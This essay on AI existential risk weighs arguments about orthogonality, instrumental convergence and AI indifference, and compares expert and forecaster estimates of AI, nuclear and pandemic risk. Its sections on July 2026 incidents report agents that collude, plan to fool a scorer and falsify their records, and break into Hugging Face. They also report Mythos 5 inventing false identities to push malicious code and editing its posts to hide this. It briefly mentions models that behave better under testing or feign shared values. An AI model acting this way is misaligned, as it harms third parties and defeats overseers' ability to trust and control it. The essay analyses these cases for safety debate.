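According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. A brilliant chemist may want to cure people or to poison them, and skill at chemistry doesn't determine which. The thesis implies only that a very capable AI could have a terrible or pointless goal, not that this is likely.

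The conflict comes from instrumental convergence, the tendency Russell described, in which systems with very different goals all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates the problem with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with red cubes, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

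A machine could threaten people while being indifferent to them. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) compares this to spraying insecticide on ants that have reached the kitchen bench, which few people do out of hatred. Agar also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who says "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else.

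### Would capable systems really behave like this?

Agar describes the argument but rejects it. Agar accepts that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to kill them, but sees no good reason to expect one to decide that. On this view, machines will gradually become able to act in the world, and the early ones will be clumsy. If a fault makes a floor-cleaning robot ram people, its makers will notice and fix it. If a computer studying cancer develops the goal of causing cancer, it will probably reveal that goal by recommending sunbeds.

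This works only if people notice the bad goal while the agent is still clumsy. Some models can recognise tests and might behave better in them. Agents have also improved unevenly, so one that counts coffee mugs badly may be excellent at hacking. Agar expected programmers to rewrite the offending lines of code, but a language model's goals are not in lines that anyone can find. Retraining may be a substitute. Training on the 200 harmless examples corrected a misaligned model, which is good evidence for Agar's view, at least for faults that developers have noticed.

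In a list of gaps in the case for AI risk, Grace doubts that capable systems will pursue goals relentlessly. A machine could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules, such as what to do with its hands in the kitchen. It would reliably tidy the house, but it would not try to buy a cleaning company to get the job done. Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and argues that customers may prefer them, because a machine that takes every opportunity to advance its goal is likely to do things its owner did not want.

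Since then, companies have begun to sell agents that work on a problem for hours or days. These agents are useful partly because they try another approach when the obvious one fails, which Grace's house-tidier would not do. Customers do want agents to stay within limits, as Grace predicted, but that demand has not been enough to make agents do so.

Grace also argues that an AI's values need not match ours perfectly, since people's values already differ and most of us live with that. Programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, so a program that learns values from examples might not leave out anything essential either. This is some reassurance that a model can learn human values, but less reason to expect that it will act on them. GPT-4o had presumably learned what people think of murder before Betley's team trained it on insecure code. Grace herself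 mentions that a system might understand what its trainers want and pretend to share their values.

Grace also objects that an AI with short-term goals would have no reason to take over the world, just as someone who only wants to win their current chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon getting rich to hire a coach. This is a strong reason to doubt that most AI systems would try to cause extinction, but a weaker reason to expect no harm, since an agent can do a lot of damage in a week.

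Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI has no inherited drive to survive or dominate, because developers select it for being useful, and that its goals come from its users. Animals, by contrast, compete for food and status because natural selection eliminated those that did not. Heylighen concludes that people have no reason to fear that AI will want to enslave or exterminate them.

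Heylighen's more original argument uses the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how a system can know what to ignore. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. The real world offers far more, and no computer could examine them all. Any intelligent system therefore needs a sense of what is relevant, and Heylighen argues that values provide it.

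Language models learn from human writing which possibilities are worth considering, and they absorb human values along with it. A model designing a paperclip factory will therefore never consider using people as raw material, because nothing in its training text makes that a plausible next step. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack this guidance. If it tried to remove every possible obstacle, it would have to consider an endless list of them, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

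But an agent does not have to consider everything. Chess programs beat the best human players despite the 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves because they ignore most of them. An agent that wants to remove obstacles can likewise start with the one in its way. It can also know what is relevant without having good values, just as a burglar will notice the same open window as a security guard.

There are a great many crime novels, and Vetter and colleagues traced harmful features in models back to stories about villains. This counts against Heylighen's claim that published writing seldom contains plans for crimes and usually condemns them. Heylighen's claim that AI has not inherited an emperor's ambition is more plausible. But Heylighen also describes an AI that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the boss. Heylighen expects developers to be able to train this behavior out,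 but the example suggests that a helpful system with no ambitions of its own might use harm as a means to an end. In July 2026 two groups of agents did this outside the laboratory.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Early that month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs.

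For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that some of the agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for others, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. In about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

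Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not hand it in because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. So they started looking for ways to fool the scorer or falsify their records. Some hoped to learn more about the scorer from private material at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents joined the attack on the company, and they got as far as running their own commands on its servers.

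The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part, although Agar had expected a community of AIs to restrain its unfriendly members, as human communities do. At least one agent refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes that agent's reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious.

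An intent to get a passing score explains the agents' behaviour well. If they had wanted only the flag, they would have stopped once they could produce it, and if they had wanted to hurt Hugging Face, they would have had no reason to spend days on the scorer beforehand. The intent to pass also fits the sharp fall in activity at the end of the attack, after the agents found little about the scorer, although many of them, including the main organisers, had also reached the end of their runs by then. Searle, who denied that machines have motives, could say that the agents only behaved as if they wanted to pass, but Hugging Face would still have had to deal with the intrusion.

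The investigators did not assess how much damage the break-in did, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The three investigators also had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their account of the motive is therefore plausible but provisional.

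The test itself contributed to the result. Agents with impossible tasks had no honest way to pass, and a researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. But real work also includes impossible tasks, and people don't usually expect an employee who can't meet a target to break into another company.

### Mythos 5 and the fake programmers

Later in July AISI was running a different hacking test, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against hacking off. On the 28th its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

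In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that the public uses. It researched the people who maintained the software, invented several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left messages inviting other agents to collaborate, and some later agents found and used what it had left behind.

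The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on a person being alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

According to AISI, the agent was trying to solve the challenge. Nobody had told it either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Its goal of solving the challenge explains why it kept going after a refusal and invented people who might be more persuasive.

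But that goal does not fully explain the agent's behaviour. In some runs, the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to succeed as intended. If it had used deception only as a means to that goal, we would expect it to stop when it could succeed honestly. It may not have recognised that the honest route was easier, or its training may have made it quick to try anything that might work.

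Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have thought it was in a simulation, which would make its intentions towards real people hard to infer. In August AISI could not say to what extent the agent had believed this, and described the evidence so far as mixed. The agent edited its earlier posts, which suggests that it expected readers to object, but it might have done the same if it thought the readers were simulated.

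The US Department of Homeland Security uses the term "accidental hazard" for sources of unintended harm. The term fits a leaking chemical tank better than an AI agent that invents colleagues to argue its case.

### Would malice be worse than indifference?

An indifferent system does harm only while harm is useful to it, so people can try to prevent the harm by making it less useful, without having to defeat the system. If OpenAI removed the impossible tasks from its test, for example, an agent would have an honest way to pass and less reason to attack anybody. This won't always be enough, because Mythos 5 ignored an honest route in some runs. The approach doesn't work on a malicious system, because harm is its goal. If defenders protect one target, it has a reason to look for another, and finishing a task won't make it stop.

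Malice would matter most in an attempt at extinction, since an indifferent AI would usually have no reason to hunt down the last people on remote islands. The exception is an indifferent system whose goal has no natural end, like Bostrom's paperclip machine, which would eventually use the islands for material too. A goal of making a million paperclips would be much safer than a goal of making as many as possible, though neither involves malice.

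Malice is probably much rarer than indifference. Either a person has to ask for it, as ChaosGPT's user did, or training has to make the model act like a villain, which happened consistently in only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. Indifference seems to require only a capable agent, a difficult task and weak limits on how to do it. Those conditions produced two serious incidents in one month, with models from two companies, while OpenAI and a government institute were testing for dangerous abilities.

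If malicious AI agents are much rarer than indifferent ones, they are the greater danger only if each can do far more damage, which depends on its capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that indifferent agents kill 1,000 people a year in many small incidents, and that a malicious agent appears once in ten years. If the malicious agent kills 5,000 people, malice causes an average of 500 deaths a year, half as many as indifference. If it kills a million, the average is 100,000 a year.

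Crude malice may also be easier to catch. ChaosGPT posted its plans on Twitter, and models with emergent misalignment often reveal it in their answers to ordinary questions. A more capable malicious system might hide its intent, but its developer would have every reason to remove the malice once it was discovered. Indifference to harm is harder to remove, because an agent that will try anything to finish a difficult job is close to what customers are paying for. The developer has to remove the willingness to harm people while keeping the persistence.

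## How do experts rank AI against nuclear war and pandemics?

Comparing rare malicious agents with common indifferent ones requires probabilities, as does comparing AI with nuclear war. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but since 2020 several researchers have published estimates that compare AI with older dangers. These estimates cover disasters that AI causes for any reason, so they don't isolate the danger from malice.

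### Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause an "existential catastrophe" within a hundred years, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, as would a collapse or tyranny from which people could never recover. Ord gave unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war 1 in 1,000 and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000.

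Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online commentary, calls even that margin surprisingly narrow. If the margin is right, AI still ranks well above nuclear war, because the lowest figure for AI would be about 3% and the highest for nuclear war would be 0.3%. But engineered pandemics could rank above AI.

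Ord rated the risk from nuclear war low partly because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with existing arsenals could kill everyone. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, he said that nuclear risk had risen since the book because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was running out. The news about AI was mixed. Language models are not agents unless someone builds them into agents, and their training data includes a great deal about human values, but the world's largest companies had begun racing one another to improve them.

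### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

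The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. They asked about deadly pathogens only in separate surveys, because an open discussion might have given somebody dangerous ideas. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's figures.

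| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their median forecasts imply that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would kill nearly everyone, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54, though ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what any individual thought. RAND's physical analysis also found that humanity would probably survive a nuclear war. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI that still worked after a catastrophe might pursue the survivors.

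The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the median nuclear expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8% and of extinction at 0.55%. AI ranks above nuclear weapons on both measures, but each group was judging its own subject, and there were only 13 nuclear experts.

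There is even less evidence on pathogens. Bridget Williams, who wrote up those results, says that every group considered biological risks the least likely of the three to cause extinction. Yet her table gives a median of 1.01% for the biology experts, which is higher than the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons. The 1.01% figure covers natural as well as engineered diseases and comes from seven people.

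The ranking also depends on the date. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, while nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear one at 1%. For a catastrophe by 2050, the order was reversed, with 5% for AI and 3.4% for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers, whereas most of the forecasters' fears about AI concerned systems that nobody had yet built.

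*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The two groups still mostly agreed about how to divide resources. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the dangers. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded compared with nuclear risk, although they would still have given nuclear risk more in total.

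### How the predictions of AI progress turned out

The forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on three tests of AI models and one mathematics competition, and the experts had given it 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

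Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. General scepticism about new technology doesn't explain this, because both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if people developed artificial general intelligence by 2070. The survey defined such intelligence roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour. Without that condition, they had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. Anyone who thinks AI is now more likely to reach that level than it seemed in 2022 therefore has a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate.

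Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no link between a person's accuracy on those questions and their view of long-term risks. Someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about what a capable system would do, so the experts were not necessarily right about extinction as well.

Forecasts of AI progress have since improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The exception was a test of hacking, where they were 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because hacking is the kind of attack in which AI has so far helped criminals most.

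The institute has also run a regular panel of AI experts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists the subjects of the first three rounds as AI progress, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects. None covered extinction, so the 2022 ranking is more out of date than the panel's forecasts on those subjects.

### Surveys of researchers and of language models

AI researchers have given higher estimates than the superforecasters, but they were answering a broader question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question set no deadline and included futures in which everyone survives but AI permanently holds power. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

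*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models the same question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is not evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text that probably included the researchers' answers, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether the more capable models gave higher figures because they have some information about their own abilities, but the study cannot show this.

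Kauk also asked each model for the most likely cause of such a disaster. The answer was loss of control over AI in 88% of responses and malicious use by people in almost none.

When AI researchers name their greatest worry, far more choose malicious use than existential risk. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post about a survey that *Nature* covered in April, reports that 11% named malicious use and 3% existential risk. The title misrepresents the result, because the survey asked only for each person's greatest worry, and even the most popular answer drew just 11%. A researcher could see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

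### Deaths that belong in two rows

If an AI broke into a military network and started a nuclear war, the tournament would count the deaths as nuclear because they would not have happened without the weapons, but AI would also have caused them. Hadshar's summary of the forecasters' reasoning lists both nuclear weapons and engineered diseases among the ways AI might kill on a huge scale, so at least some forecasters counted such deaths under AI.

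How analysts count catastrophes that involve both AI and nuclear weapons can have a large effect on a ranking. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 4%, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, and half of the AI catastrophes are nuclear wars that AI starts. Adding the two gives 6%, but the chance of either is 5%, because the sum counts the shared wars twice. Counting those wars only as nuclear lowers AI's figure to 1%, while counting them only as AI lowers nuclear war's figure to 3%, though the total risk is 5% either way.

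Someone deciding how many warheads to keep should count nuclear wars caused by AI as a nuclear risk, because they could not happen without warheads, while someone deciding whether to connect AI to a military network should count them as an AI risk. The sceptic's conclusion is about what AI adds to existing dangers, so the sceptic has to count every war and epidemic that would not have happened without AI.

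In his talk, Ord discusses another shared case, in which language models could make it easier for people to create pandemics. He discusses this as a change in pandemic risk. An AI that released a virus for its own purposes would presumably go in his row for unaligned AI. It is less clear where he would put a person who used a powerful AI to seize control of the world, because, as the commentary on his table points out, he never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The three cases of malicious AI may therefore be spread over several rows of his table, which doesn't show how much each case contributes.

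### What the past can tell a forecaster

Natural pandemics have the longest historical record. The forecasters usually estimated that a disease capable of killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had appeared in about 0.3% of years. If that rate continued, the chance of another by 2100 would be about 21%. Most forecasters gave a lower chance because medicine has improved.

Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years at the time of the tournament and had never killed 10% of humanity. Some forecasters applied the "rule of three", which says that if something has not happened in *n* years, its yearly chance is probably no more than 3 divided by *n*, or 3.9% in this case. But a yearly chance of 3.9% would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely, so the record rules out very few forecasts.

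Others tried to count near misses, such as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and guess how likely each was to end in war. One team reported that different starting points changed the answer tenfold or more.

There is no historical record of AI takeover. The closest things to near misses are a handful of incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody knows how likely any of them was to lead to disaster. The forecasters had to rely on arguments about what future systems might be able to do and might aim at, and informed people disagree enormously about these. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

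How a question is phrased also affects people's estimates of small probabilities. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that when the institute asked the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the experts and superforecasters were probably less easily swayed, since they had thought about the subject or were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could reverse a ranking in which AI leads by a factor of five.

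### Are the experts self-selected?

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study the danger and to spend four months discussing it. The tournament's organisers recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement adds that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed.

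Defenders of the experts can point out that the superforecasters, whom nobody chose for their fear of AI, also ranked it as the most likely cause of human extinction. The superforecasters had a bias of their own, since they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. People may also become worried about a subject because they study it closely, in which case their worry is a reason to listen to them.

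The way the experts were selected probably raised their estimates. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so having too many worried participants would raise all three and might not change their order. The order would change if those participants had joined because of AI in particular, and experts and superforecasters did differ most on AI. The experts' 12% is therefore weaker evidence than the superforecasters' ranking for extinction, which is surprising from a group so doubtful about AI progress.

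### Do the numbers help anyone decide?

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, writes in Scientific American that his team doubted whether such forecasts were useful for making policy or reducing risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the same case at length. A 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would justify making AI a top priority for society, so a government that believed a baseless 10% estimate could make a very expensive mistake.

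People who publish estimates reply that governments have to set priorities anyway, and that an official who refuses to give a number still acts on a guess. According to the commentary on Ord's table, writing the guesses down lets readers see where they disagree with him. Ord claims only to show roughly how large each risk is.

This is a fair defence of using the estimates to organise an argument, but they are not reliable enough to settle one. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put nuclear extinction at about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. A government could therefore cite respectable estimates for funding either pandemic prevention or defence first. Vermeer instead worked out what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. That approach gives governments specific things to watch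 for, such as an AI gaining control of chemical plants, but no way to decide how much to spend on watching for them.

### Does the ranking distract from present harms?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers signed it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that AI does not belong on that list.

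Some experts accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance through a fault in an automated nuclear system. But they consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, because AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs. Before AI could do without people, companies would have to automate mining, shipping and manufacturing, and each step would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

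Lawmakers and researchers can work on only so many problems at once. Richards and colleagues fear that a focus on extinction will draw attention away from surveillance, disinformation, lost jobs and biased decisions, which already hurt people. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite punishment makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God may be. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice. They note that societies do not reason this way about asteroids, spending little on them even though one could also end civilisation.

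The reply to the wager is that the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on an infinite loss. A catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, would kill at least 820 million people at today's population. The superforecasters, the less worried of the two groups, gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, which works out to more than 17 million expected deaths. They gave all natural causes other than disease, including asteroids, a 0.05% chance, so by their estimates AI is about 40 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. A critic can still reject the 2.13%, but that is an objection to the probability rather than to the use of an infinite loss.

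Vermeer shares some of the critics' doubts, but he answers their point about attention by arguing that methods for lowering the risk of extinction would also reduce AI's smaller and more certain harms. Richards and colleagues partly agree, since they support research on how to detect manipulation by AI. Work on keeping agents within their instructions would likewise help to prevent both another break-in like the one at Hugging Face and anything worse.

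The two aims sometimes conflict. A law against publishing powerful models might keep them away from terrorists and make a runaway system less likely, but Richards and colleagues warn that it could also make AI companies less open and help a few of them monopolise the market. A legislator would have to choose between the two aims, and a shared interest in safety would not make that easier.

The dangers overlap, which weakens the argument that concern about AI takes effort away from preventing nuclear war and pandemics. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases. Each measure would protect people from other people and also leave a hostile AI with fewer ways to cause harm.
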